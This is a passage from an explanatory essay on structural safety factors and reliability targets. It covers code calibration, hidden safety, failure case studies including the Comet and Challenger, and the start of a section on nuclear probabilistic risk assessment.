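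They treated the loads the same way. The weight of a structure averages 5 per cent more than designers assume, with a scatter of 10 per cent. The strongest wind load in 50 years averages only 78 per cent of the nominal value, but its scatter is 37 per cent, and for earthquake loads the scatter exceeds 100 per cent. Where the group had too few data, they used professional judgment. They might, for example, infer the scatter from a range that experience suggested would contain about 95 per cent of the values.

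With these inputs, they calculated β for many members that just satisfied the codes of the time. The probabilities below follow from $P_f = \Phi(-\beta)$ and cover 50 years.

| Typical member under the existing codes | β | Calculated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Brick wall, inspected workmanship, floor load | 7.4 | 1 in 15 trillion |
| The same wall, uninspected | 4.7 | 1 in 770,000 |
| Factory-made prestressed concrete beam, floor load | 3.6 | 1 in 6,300 |
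| Reinforced concrete beam, floor load | 2.8 | 1 in 390 |
| Steel beam, floor load | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| Glued timber beam, floor load | 2.2 to 2.6 | 1 in 72 to 1 in 210 |
| Concrete beam with minimum shear reinforcement | 2.0 | 1 in 44 |
| Steel beam, earthquake, Boston | 2.0 | 1 in 44 |
| Steel beam, earthquake, Los Angeles | 1.5 | 1 in 15 |

Many beams and columns had values between 2.5 and 3.0, and engineers generally agreed that such designs were satisfactory. The group then set targets of 3.0 for a structure's weight combined with floor or snow loads, 2.5 when wind was included, and 1.75 for earthquakes. It said the new rules should lead to essentially the same designs overall as accepted practice, because codes evolve and code writers should change them cautiously.

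Ellingwood and his colleagues listed four ways the profession could respond to the low values for wind and earthquakes. Engineers could show that their simplified calculations overstated these loads or understated the strength of the building, justify why the values for ordinary loads were higher than necessary, explain why lower safety was acceptable for wind and earthquakes, or agree to raise safety for those loads. The group saw arguments for and against each and left the debate to the profession. They kept the low targets because buildings did not seem to be having problems. They also suspected that part of the difference was only apparent, since cladding and neighbouring members share wind loads in ways that the calculation left out.

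Solving for the factors was the last step. For each mixture of loads, the group calculated the resistance that would hit the target exactly, $R_i^{\text{target}}$, and compared it with the resistance that a fixed set of factors would require, $R_i^{\text{code}}$. They looked for the factors that made the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i p_i \left(R_i^{\text{target}} - R_i^{\text{code}}\right)^2$$

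The weight $p_i$ represents how common each mixture is, and the group had to estimate it without much data. Squaring the differences penalises a beam that is too strong as heavily as one that is too weak by the same amount.

The group adjusted some of the calculated factors. The best factor for the structure's own weight was about 1.10, but the group doubted that the profession would accept such a low value and used 1.2. For floor loads, the best factor was 2.10 for steel beams, 1.83 for one grade of reinforced concrete and 1.38 for glued timber. Separate factors would have been inconvenient in buildings that mix materials, so the group chose 1.6 for all of them and let each material's committee adjust its own resistance factor. The resulting rules included $1.2 \times \text{weight} + 1.6 \times \text{floor load}$, with the same factors that Dr. Drang gives for American practice today.

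For steel beams with a resistance factor of 0.85, the reliability index across five typical load cases ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 under the old rules and from 2.5 to 3.0 under the new ones. The required strength of most steel members changed little. A typical roof beam had to be about 4 per cent stronger than before, and a typical floor beam with a large loaded area could be about 4 per cent weaker.

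### Experience in a new form

The small change in the steel was deliberate. Code writers chose the American target of 3.0 because it describes buildings that people already accepted, so the target adds no separate evidence that buildings are safe enough. That evidence is still the service record of the accepted buildings. Larsen and Raju, two NASA engineers who want to bring partial factors into a field that uses a single factor, describe the building codes similarly in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*. They say calibration gave new structures about the same reliability as the old ones, with less variation.

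Some past safety factors were shaped by accidents of history. Teichgräber's (2024) doctoral thesis on partial factors, *On the edge of structural code development*, describes how Britain lowered its factor for reinforcing steel from 2.0 in 1939 because steel was short. Designers then used 1.6 for members in bending and 1.8 for members in direct tension. Engineers found the lower values acceptable and settled on 1.7 for both cases after the war. Anyone who later calculated β for British concrete beams and used it as a target would have carried the effects of that shortage into the new code.

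Ellingwood argues that engineers can no longer defend setting safety factors by experience alone, because technology changes quickly and trial and error may have unacceptable consequences. He is right that probabilities help when designs change. If a new material has twice the scatter of the old one, an engineer with a β target can work out how much to raise a factor, which would be hard to do by judgment. But the target still came from trial and error with older structures. In its background report, JRC pays special attention to glass, fibre-reinforced polymers and membranes, which the second generation of the European codes covers. Load-bearing structures made from them have a much shorter record than brick or steel, and their designers have to use a target based on materials that fail in other ways.

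Calibration can at least expose inconsistencies. The brick wall's 7.4 and the concrete beam's 2.0 in shear are hard to reconcile if people care equally about both failures. Ellingwood's group thought some masonry walls could probably be less conservative, and suggested higher reliability for failures that come without warning, such as those in shear. Their worked example for concrete used 3.5 for these failures and 3.0 for those that give warning. The difference reflects a judgment about consequences that they could not have derived from the old codes.

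Engineers can also choose a target by weighing the cost of making a structure safer against the losses from failure. JCSS's *Target Reliability* gives a table of values from this kind of calculation. For an ordinary building with moderate consequences of failure and normal costs of safety, the target β is 4.2 for a period of one year, or a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000. The targets range from 3.1, where safety is expensive and little is at stake, to 4.7, where safety is cheap and a failure would be serious. JCSS also recommends a lower target where the scatter in loads or strengths exceeds 40 per cent, because high reliability would then cost too much. This is one possible justification for the low American target for earthquakes.

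The cost-benefit method is not fully independent of past practice. JCSS notes that its target values are compatible with calibration studies, which is reassuring but also means that the committee did not have to defend targets that conflicted with the reliability of existing buildings. The method is also simplest to apply when the losses are mainly economic. If the main loss is human life, the calculation needs a value for a life or an acceptable cost per life saved, and JCSS acknowledges that the best level of reliability then becomes controversial.

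### The European targets

The Eurocodes, the design codes shared by European countries, set a target β of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary structures, which is a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. A β value means little without its period. If every year were an independent trial, the JCSS value of 4.2 for one year would become about 3.2 over 50 years, well below the Eurocode target. The years are not independent, because a beam that is weak in its first year stays weak, so the gap is smaller than this conversion suggests.

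Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, checked how well the new codes, then due by 2026, would meet the target. They defined 810 design cases covering nine combinations of material and failure mode under various mixtures of weight, wind, snow and floor load. For each case they calculated β for the smallest structure the code allowed.

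The codes let each country choose among three formulas for combining loads. The average β, weighted by how common each case is, was 3.74 for the first formula, close to the target, and 3.51 and 3.48 for the other two. Individual cases under the first formula ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 290,000. A structure can therefore comply with the code and still be far from its target reliability. As Teichgräber puts it, designers who use partial factors achieve the target only on average across all structures.

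A large part of the spread comes from a simplification. The codes apply the same factor of 1.5 to wind, snow and floor loads, although these are not equally uncertain. As a trial, Köhler and colleagues gave each load its own factor and used a method very like the American one of 1980 to find the best values:

| Load | Present factor | Trial factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent load | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 |
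| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 |
| Floor load | 1.5 | 1.60 |

With these factors, the standard deviation of β among the cases fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Most of the remaining variation was between materials. The authors call the trial preliminary but argue that the current scatter wastes material, because some structures are much stronger than they need to be.

They are more cautious about the averages. Countries have used the three formulas for about twenty years, and nobody has reported more failures where the apparently weaker ones apply. This is only some reassurance. An average β of 3.48 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 4,000 over 50 years instead of 1 in 14,000, and a difference that small would be very hard to detect in twenty years of reports about buildings of every kind.

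### Why engineers call the result notional

Nobody involved took the American figures literally. They would mean that about one in 15 steel beams in Los Angeles that just met the old code would fail in an earthquake within 50 years, while a brick wall would be safe for longer than the age of the universe. SP 577 was already calling such probabilities "notional" in 1980, fit at best for comparing designs.

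One reason is that "failure" here means a single member reaching a limit, such as yielding. In a real building, neighbouring members often take over some of the load, but designers who use partial factors rarely analyse the structure as a whole. Another reason is that the calculation leaves out human error, a major cause of collapse. The first omission raises the calculated probability of failure and the second lowers it, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

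The result also depends on the method. SP 577 works through the example of a steel beam whose yield stress and cross-section both vary. An engineer can define failure as the bending moment exceeding the beam's bending strength, or as the stress in the steel exceeding its yield stress. The two conditions are mechanically equivalent, but a simple method based on the averages gives a β of 3.97 for the first and 4.28 for the second. The group adopted a more advanced method, which works from the checking point instead of the averages and so gives the same β for either condition. It also allows for the skewed distribution of the yield stress, and it gives 5.14. The three values correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 28,000, 1 in 110,000 and 1 in 7 million for the same beam.

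Comparisons can still be valid despite such problems if the engineer uses the same method and inputs throughout. If everyone overstates the scatter in floor loads, the β of every floor beam will be too low, but a beam with a higher β will probably still be safer than one with a lower β. Code calibration requires only such comparisons, because the group measured the old and new designs with the same procedure, and any error in it affects both.

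Comparisons between codes are much less trustworthy. The American target for floor loads, a reliability index of 3.0 over 50 years, corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 740, and the Eurocode target to about 1 in 14,000. European floors are not necessarily nineteen times safer, because each target depends on its own assumptions about loads, strengths and errors in the formulas. A committee that borrowed a target without its assumptions could end up with a quite different building.

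### Hidden safety

Some of the reserve in a building, called hidden safety, does not appear in any safety factor. It comes from code writers, who have often simplified calculations by choosing values that overstate the load or understate the resistance. Hidden safety did not distort calibration as long as designers kept using the same simple models, because the people who set the factors had used those models too.

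Hidden safety can change whether a code appears to meet its reliability targets. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, found that the official wind and snow maps of several European countries overstate the loads. When the calculation accounts for this bias, the Eurocodes meet their targets. Otherwise, the factors appear to need raising, which would make builders use more material unnecessarily. Köhler and colleagues' trial factors of 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow allow for some overstatement in the load models, about 3 per cent for wind and 19 per cent for snow, but they would be higher than necessary in any country whose maps overstate the loads further.

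The opposite mistake, keeping the same factor after switching to a better model, is more dangerous. Suppose a simple model overstates the load by 30 per cent on average, and the designer applies a factor of 1.5 to its answer. The real factor is then 1.95 on average. If the designer switches to a model with no bias and keeps the 1.5, the real factor drops to 1.5. The better model also makes smaller errors, which improves safety, so the overall effect depends on whether that improvement outweighs the lower factor.

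Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022), in *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, examined how much the Eurocode overstates wind load. The code multiplies four quantities: the wind pressure at the site, an allowance for terrain and height, a coefficient for the building's shape, and a factor for gusts and vibration. The authors estimated that the correct values average 80, 80, 90 and 100 per cent of the code's. If the four errors are independent, the correct wind load averages about 58 per cent of the code's.

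They then supposed that engineers replaced the code's values with site measurements and wind tunnel tests, which they assumed to be unbiased and more precise. They modeled replacing each of the four quantities separately and all four together, over a range of typical structures. All the figures below except the extra factor are relative to the ordinary Eurocode design. "Required resistance" is an average.

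| Part replaced | Required resistance | Failure probability | Extra factor to restore safety | Required resistance with that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Terrain and height | 0.84 | 3.05 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Shape | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Gusts and vibration | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| All four | 0.62 | 4.22 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

Replacing all four reduced the required resistance by 38 per cent and raised the annual failure probability more than fourfold, from about 3 to about 13 in 100,000. An engineer who had paid for the wind tunnel tests might well have believed the building was safer than before.

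The separate rows show both effects. The code's values for wind pressure and terrain had the same average bias. For wind pressure, the scatter in the error fell from 30 to 10 per cent, which made up for nearly all of the lost bias. For terrain, it fell only from 15 to 5 per cent, which offset less of the loss, and the failure probability tripled. The code's value for gusts and vibration had no bias, so a better model could only reduce the failure probability.

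Teichgräber and colleagues do not conclude that engineers should keep the crude model. Multiplying the wind factor by 1.20, from 1.5 to 1.8, returns the average failure probability to its old level, and the required resistance is still 30 per cent lower than under the ordinary rules. This is possible because engineers using the better model add strength where the wind is severe and remove it elsewhere. The saving in material would probably be smaller than 30 per cent, because the calculation left out other requirements, such as limits on sagging.

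The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because measuring hidden safety means comparing a model with the true load, which nobody knows. The authors had to combine data with expert judgment, and they warn that the results are sensitive to these estimates of model accuracy and that the factor of 1.20 applies only to their example. The direction of the combined result is more convincing, because it requires only that the old model was conservative and that the improvement in precision is too small to compensate for losing that conservatism.

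Code writers calibrate a partial factor for a particular model, so a designer who changes the model has to reconsider the factor. Similarly, a low factor for ASME's nuclear components was safe only with the inspections that went with it.

Spacecraft engineers handle a similar reserve more openly, as a separate number that someone has to decide to give up. Larsen and Raju describe this uncertainty factor, usually at least 1.5, which engineers apply to their first estimates of the loads. Engineers reduce it as the design and its models mature, and drop it once they have built the structure, verified the model and settled the forces. Larsen and Raju call the practice empirical and arbitrary, and complain that it adds weight that designers may never remove.

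## What a safety factor covers and what it misses

Engineers who calculate safety factors the same way can still disagree about what the factors are for. Hansson, following standard accounts of structural mechanics, lists five sources of failure that a factor compensates for: higher loads or worse material than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, possibly unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Zipay and colleagues, who have decades of combined experience with spacecraft structures at NASA, assign the factor a much narrower purpose and complain that experienced engineers keep misunderstanding it.

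| Source of trouble | Hansson | Zipay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loads above those expected | Covered | Covered |
| Extra deflection under those loads | Not listed | Covered |
| Parts thinner than the analysis assumed, but within tolerance | Not listed | Covered |
| Material weaker than expected | Covered | Not covered |
| Errors in theory or analysis | Covered | Not covered |
| Unknown failure mechanisms | Covered | Not listed |
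| Human error in design or manufacture | Covered | Not covered |

NASA's engineers exclude weak material from what the safety factor covers because the design strength already allows for variation in the material. Aerospace designers take an alloy's strength from tables, typically a value that 90 or 99 per cent of the material will exceed, and apply the factor on top. Inspectors are responsible for manufacturing faults. Zipay and colleagues call it merely "serendipitous" if a part with a misdrilled hole survives because of its spare strength.

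Their argument about analysis is weaker. They say the factor cannot be there to correct errors in computer models because it is older than computers. But the aircraft whose service record led to the factor of 1.5 were analysed by hand, with rough approximations, so the strength that kept them intact must also have made up for some errors of analysis, whether or not anyone intended it to.

The two lists conflict less than they seem to, because Hansson describes what spare strength can do, while the NASA engineers specify who may rely on it. A beam that can carry 50 per cent more than its expected load will hold if the load is 30 per cent too high, or if an analyst underestimates the stress by the same amount. But it may not survive both. Suppose the load on a part with a factor of 1.5 is 20 per cent higher than expected, the material is 10 per cent weaker, and the true stress is 15 per cent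 above the calculated one. The remaining factor is $1.5 \times 0.9 / (1.2 \times 1.15) = 0.98$, and the part breaks. If the people responsible for loads, materials and analysis each assume that the whole reserve is there for their own mistakes, their combined errors can exceed it.

Even the permitted uses of a safety factor leave less of it for unexpected problems. For most Shuttle parts, analysts could assume a thickness up to 10 per cent above the minimum on the drawing. If they assumed the full 10 per cent, a part in tension made at the minimum thickness would carry 10 per cent more stress than calculated, which reduces a factor of 1.4 to about 1.27. For parts that might buckle, the allowance was only 5 per cent, but it could reduce the factor to about 1.21 because the buckling load of a thin plate rises with the cube of its thickness.

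### When spare strength helps

The most ambitious item on Hansson's list is the unknown failure mechanism. Spare strength can help against an unforeseen failure, but only if that failure also depends on strength.

Sometimes it does. In 1979 a TWA Boeing 727 rolled over at 39,000 feet and lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds, exceeding the speed limit for its airframe. The crew regained control and landed. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes after an engine failed and the captain lost his bearings in cloud. The people on board felt up to 5 g. No designer had planned for either sequence of events, but in both cases the danger to the wings was still an excessive load, so it didn't matter how the load came about. (The safety factor was probably not the only reserve involved. Large airliners usually have a limit load of 2.5 g, so a factor of 1.5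 accounts for 3.75 g. The rest presumably came from hidden safety, or from the aircraft weighing less than the maximum.)

A safety factor calculated for a single heavy load may be of little use when the structure's own movement generates the load, when the metal deteriorates in service, or when the part that fails was not meant to provide strength.

### Tacoma Narrows: strong enough for the wind

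The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a main span of 2,800 feet, but its deck was only 39 feet wide, with solid side girders 8 feet deep. It opened in July 1940 and fell that November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán and Glenn Woodruff investigated the collapse for the US government and reported in 1941 that the bridge was well designed and built to resist the static forces, including wind, that engineers usually considered.

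People often say the bridge could have withstood a steady wind of 120 miles per hour. Wind pressure rises with the square of the speed, so if that figure is right, the bridge had a safety factor of about 8 against a steady sideways push from the wind on the morning of the collapse.

The deck failed by twisting. As it twisted, it changed the flow of air around it, and the changed flow pushed it further in the direction it was already moving. A simplified equation for the twist angle θ shows why this is dangerous:

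$$I\,\ddot\theta + (c - a)\,\dot\theta + k\,\theta = 0$$

Here $I$ is the deck's rotational inertia, $k$ is its stiffness, $c$ is the damping that takes energy out of the motion, and $a$ is the effect of the wind, which adds energy. The value of $a$ depends on the wind speed and the shape of the deck. Twisting dies away while $a$ is smaller than $c$, but grows in proportion to $e^{(a-c)t/2I}$ once $a$ is larger.

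Strength determines only the angle at which something breaks, and it does not appear in the equation. If the motion doubles every minute, a deck that can survive twice the angle will last one minute longer. But the growth eventually levels off, and the Tacoma deck twisted violently for about an hour before the main span fell. A stronger deck might have lasted until the wind dropped, though relying on that would be poor design.

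The replacement Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which opened in 1950, had a wider deck and open trusses 33 feet deep, which made it far stiffer and let much of the wind through. Extra steel can also add stiffness, so a designer who adds it for strength may prevent oscillation by accident. But using stronger steel to make the members thinner also makes them more flexible, which can make oscillation more likely.

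### The Comet: a strength test that hid fatigue

Two Comets, the first type of jet airliner in service, broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, killing 56 people. Their pressurised cabins had burst after about 1,290 and 900 flights.

The Comet's cabin was designed to be unusually strong. Its working pressure was 8.25 psi above that of the air outside. British rules required a cabin to withstand twice its working pressure, and the manufacturer, de Havilland, designed for two and a half times. It also tested every cabin to a third above the working pressure before delivery. The official inquiry under Lord Cohen, which reported in 1955, found that the cause was metal fatigue. Each flight stretched the cabin and let it relax, and small cracks grew from places where stress was concentrated, such as the corners of windows. De Havilland had calculated that the stress there was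 less than half the metal's breaking strength, but government investigators measured about 70 per cent at one window under normal flight conditions.

The company had tested for fatigue. A section of cabin withstood some 18,000 cycles of pressure before it failed, which seemed ample. But engineers had already used the same section for strength tests, at up to twice the working pressure. Those tests permanently stretched the metal at the most heavily stressed points. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed these points, and the compression that remained slowed the growth of cracks. This made the section more resistant to fatigue than the aircraft in service. When investigators put a Comet from the fleet in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly, its cabin failed after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including those it had already made.

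Unlike the twisting at Tacoma, fatigue depends on strength, because thicker metal carries less stress and lasts longer. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that fatigue life varies with the inverse fifth power of the stress. To extend the life from 900 flights to 10,000, a designer would have to cut the stress by a factor of $(10{,}000/900)^{1/5}$, or about 1.6. More metal would have helped, especially around the windows, and later Comets had thicker skins and rounder windows. But designers could not tell from the factor of 2.5 how much more metal they needed, because that factor compared a single application of pressure with the pressure that would burst a new cabin.

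### Errors larger than the factor

De Havilland's engineers were working at the limit of their profession's knowledge, but surveys attribute most structural failures to gross errors, such as a wrong drawing, a missing calculation or an unauthorised change on site.

Matousek and Schneider (1976) studied 800 cases of damage to structures and attributed roughly three-quarters of them, and an even larger share of the cost, to human error. Ellingwood, who led the calibration of the American building code, reviewed surveys of this kind in 1987 and concluded that random variation in loads and strengths explained only about a tenth of failures. In *Design of safe timber structures*, Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues (2007) found that about half of 127 timber structure failures came from design mistakes and a quarter from work on site, while wood quality and production together accounted for about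 a tenth.

Partial factors are meant to prevent failures from ordinary scatter, and the better they work, the fewer such failures there are to count. The surveys therefore don't show that safety factors address only a tenth of the problem. They also rely on published cases, insurance files and investigations, where people were often trying to assign blame. The definition of an error is loose as well. The Comet's fatigue test, for example, could be classed as a blunder or a gap in knowledge. Still, the surveys' results are consistent enough to show that much of the remaining risk comes from errors that the calculated failure probability leaves out.

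Spare strength covers some of these errors by luck. A member with a factor of 1.5 can lose a third of its strength and still carry the expected load, and with a factor of 2 it can lose half. In 1981 two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell and killed 114 people. Both walkways were meant to hang from the same long steel rods, but a change during construction hung the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The National Bureau of Standards found that the original connection would have had only about 60 per cent of the strength the building code required, though it would probably have held the crowd that evening. The connection as built had about 31 per cent, and it failed.

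Raising every safety factor is an expensive way to guard against such mistakes. Suppose that the chance of failure from ordinary scatter is 1 in 14,000 over a building's life, that one building in 1,000 contains a gross error, and that one in five of those fails. Errors add a risk of 1 in 5,000, for a total of about 1 in 3,700. If engineers strengthen every building until the risk from scatter is ten times smaller, the total falls only to about 1 in 4,800, assuming that the extra strength doesn't prevent failures in the flawed buildings. If they instead add a check that catches three-quarters of the errors, the total falls to about 1 in 8,200. These inputs are invented, but a check will reduce risk more than extra strength whenever errors account for most of the risk and the extra strength is too small to cover them.

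Some evidence supports checking. Matousek and Schneider judged that the next person in the process would have found about a third of the errors in their cases by looking carefully at the work. Additional checks, they judged, could have caught more than half, and about one in eight would have escaped both. They made these judgements with hindsight, which makes errors look easier to find than they were.

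Redundancy gives a structure another way to carry the load when one part fails, and robustness keeps the damage from spreading. Engineers can provide both without knowing what will go wrong. In 1968 a gas explosion on the eighteenth floor of Ronan Point, a tower block in London, blew out wall panels that supported the floors above. One corner of the building collapsed from top to bottom, and four people died. British regulations then required taller buildings either to survive the loss of such a panel or to have panels that could withstand a specified pressure. The first option works whether the panel fails because of an explosion, bad concrete or a mistake in the designer's arithmetic.

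Hansson finds the same reasoning in Sweden's plans for nuclear waste. Engineers intend to put the waste in copper canisters, surround these with clay and bury them deep in rock. He notes that ordinary probabilistic analysis would not require all these barriers. They make sense because the copper might fail for a reason the calculation leaves out, and the clay and rock could still contain the waste. Thicker copper would give less protection against such a surprise, since whatever attacks thin copper will probably attack thick copper too. Redundancy also loses much of its value if the same event can disable both the main part and its backup.

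### Challenger's "safety factor of three"

The Space Shuttle's solid rocket boosters had a backup of this kind. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and the joints between them (the field joints) were sealed with two rubber O-rings, the second in reserve for the first. In 1977 the manufacturer, Thiokol, filled a booster case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History* reports that the steel was strong enough, but the joint bent open under pressure, although the analysis had predicted that it would close. The test verified the safety factor against bursting, but it also revealed a problem with a different failure mode.

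Thiokol did not think the opening mattered much. In a report that October, Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall centre, called the unchanged design unacceptable and recommended a new one. Later tests showed that the movement could lift the second ring off the metal it was supposed to seal. In December 1982 NASA formally stopped classifying the joint as redundant, but managers at both organisations went on treating the second ring as a backup in most circumstances.

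Hot gas was not supposed to reach the O-rings, but on the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them by 0.053 inches. After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed at three times the motor's pressure. NASA approved further flights based on this 0.005-inch difference. According to the commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, the term "acceptable" erosion entered the briefings that March, and by September the term was "allowable" erosion.

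In January 1985 a Shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest so far. Gas got past the first ring in two field joints and eroded one of those rings by 0.038 inches. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman describes how officials later used this damage in deciding that Challenger was safe to fly. The erosion had gone only a third of the way to the ring's centre, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut to the centre, so the officials claimed "a safety factor of three".

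The size of this factor depended on which two numbers one compared. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, told the commission it was about two and a half, but a questioner pointed out that Mulloy's own flight reviews had relied on a margin of about 5 per cent.

| Damage a ring had survived, or needed to fail | Damage compared with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to the centre of the ring | A third of that depth, January 1985 | 3 |
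| 0.125 inches | 0.053 inches, the worst in a field joint before the accident | 2.4 |
| 0.095 inches | 0.090 inches, the largest predicted | 1.06 |
| 0.125 inches | 0.171 inches, a nozzle joint in April 1985 | 0.73 |

The last comparison is not strictly fair, because the nozzle joint was a different design. But the supposed maximum for that joint had also been 0.090 inches, and the actual erosion was almost twice as deep. Mulloy explained that the prediction held only if the first ring sealed, and that ring had not sealed on that flight. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, replied that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the field joint analysis should at least be suspect.

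Feynman objected to calling any of this a safety factor, because the O-rings were not designed to erode. A bridge may have a factor of three to cover excess loads or flaws in its material. (He evidently disagreed with the NASA engineers' view that material flaws fall outside the factor.) If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor even though it is still standing, because the design did not allow for any crack.

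Engineers can't calculate a safety factor without knowing the maximum load or damage to expect. If they don't understand why one ring eroded by 0.038 inches, they can't assume that the next won't erode three times as much. Thiokol had a formula for predicting erosion, but the company had fitted it to data from a similar material, and some measurements were twice the predicted value and others half. Feynman concluded that this scatter alone made erosion of twice the prediction reasonable to expect. Twice the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches is 0.180 inches, more than the rings had survived in any test that managers cited.

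These ratios also left out a ring's ability to spring back, which the cold reduced. A ring has to spring outwards to keep a joint sealed as the metal moves away from it, so a cold ring could fail to seal with all of its rubber intact. In 1985, Thiokol tested this by squeezing rings between metal plates and then drawing the plates apart. At 100 degrees the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

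On the evening before Challenger's launch, the forecast was for temperatures in the twenties. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the O-rings below 53 degrees, since no Shuttle had flown colder. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly told NASA that a stiff ring might move too slowly, but he could not put a number on the danger. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's people left the conference call to confer. The commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* quotes Jerry Mason, a Thiokol vice president, on that discussion. Someone pointed out that, according to a test, a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. Mason accepted that a slower ring might let some gas past and erode, but he took the test as evidence that it could tolerate the damage. His reasoning replaced the question of how quickly a cold ring would move, which Boisjoly could not quantify, with the question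 of how much of the ring could erode, for which there was a reassuring number. The managers withdrew the recommendation against launching.

The full flight record linked ring damage to cold, but those on the call looked only at flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found ring damage on three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above, but on all four at 63 or below. Challenger launched on 28 January 1986 with its booster joints at an estimated 31 degrees. A joint in the right booster leaked, and the Shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

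Feynman found a similar problem in the turbine blades of the main engines, where the factor applied to running time. A civil aviation rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engines in service would, and a cracked blade counted as a failure. NASA eventually allowed 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which the earliest known crack had appeared, so the factor had fallen from 2 to 1. NASA defended the limit by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, since half of that time was still above the limit, but two others that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. Some then argued that only a blade that broke completely should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly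 enough, but nobody had established that they did.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The same disagreement appeared in NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and management at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, by management's estimate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. For main engine failure alone, management again estimated 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, engineers at Marshall 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100.

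A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 24. Feynman allowed for early design faults that engineers find and correct, and suggested a rate of 1 in 50 for mature rockets. He thought special care in selecting and inspecting parts might bring the rate somewhat below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". This reply seems to treat the need for a crewed rocket to be safe as evidence that it is.

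Challenger was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least one loss by then was $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or about 22 per cent. If it was 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure, the chance was about 1 in 4,000. One accident can't establish the true rate, but a loss by then was nearly 900 times as likely under the engineers' estimate, and NASA's later risk assessments were much closer to that estimate than to the managers'.

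## Building a failure probability from component failures

NASA's engineers and managers could disagree by a factor of 1,000 about the Shuttle's failure probability partly because it had flown too few times to show who was right. Nuclear engineers faced a harder version of this problem. By 1978, commercial reactors of the main American kind had run for several hundred reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and none had suffered a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) point out in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that such a record sets only an upper limit on the probability of a core melt.

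Engineers therefore start with component failures. Pumps and valves fail often enough to have known failure rates, and engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to combine these rates into the probability of an accident that nobody has yet seen.

### From a failed pump to a melted core

The analyst begins with an initiating event, something that upsets normal operation, such as a broken pipe. An event tree runs forward in time from that event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. Each complete path through the tree is an accident sequence.

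To find how likely a safeguard is to fail, the analyst draws a fault tree, which traces the failure back to its possible causes. If any one of several causes is enough, they meet at an "or" gate, and their probabilities roughly add up. If all of them are needed, they meet at an "and" gate, and their probabilities multiply, provided the causes are independent. The tree ends in single components, whose failure rates come from operating records, tests or, if neither is available, expert judgement.

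The frequency of core damage is the sum over all the sequences that lead to it:

$$F = \sum_i f_i \; p_{i1}\, p_{i2} \cdots$$

Here $f_i$ is how often the initiating event of sequence $i$ occurs, and each $p$ is the probability that the next safeguard fails, given what has already gone wrong.

Take an imaginary reactor whose emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one valve that has to open. Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands and the valve once in 50,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands. Adding the valve gives 21 failures of emergency cooling in a million demands. The plant has two initiating events:

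| Initiating event | Times per year | Emergency cooling fails | Operators fail to restore cooling in time | Core damage per 10 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cooling stops | 1 in 10 | 21 in a million | 1 in 10 | 2.1 |
| A large pipe breaks | 1 in 1,000 | 21 in a million | Certain (no time) | 0.2 |

The total is about one core-damage accident in 4.3 million years. But two pumps of the same make, which the same crew maintains and the same cable supplies, will sometimes fail for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If 5 per cent of each pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the probability of losing both is

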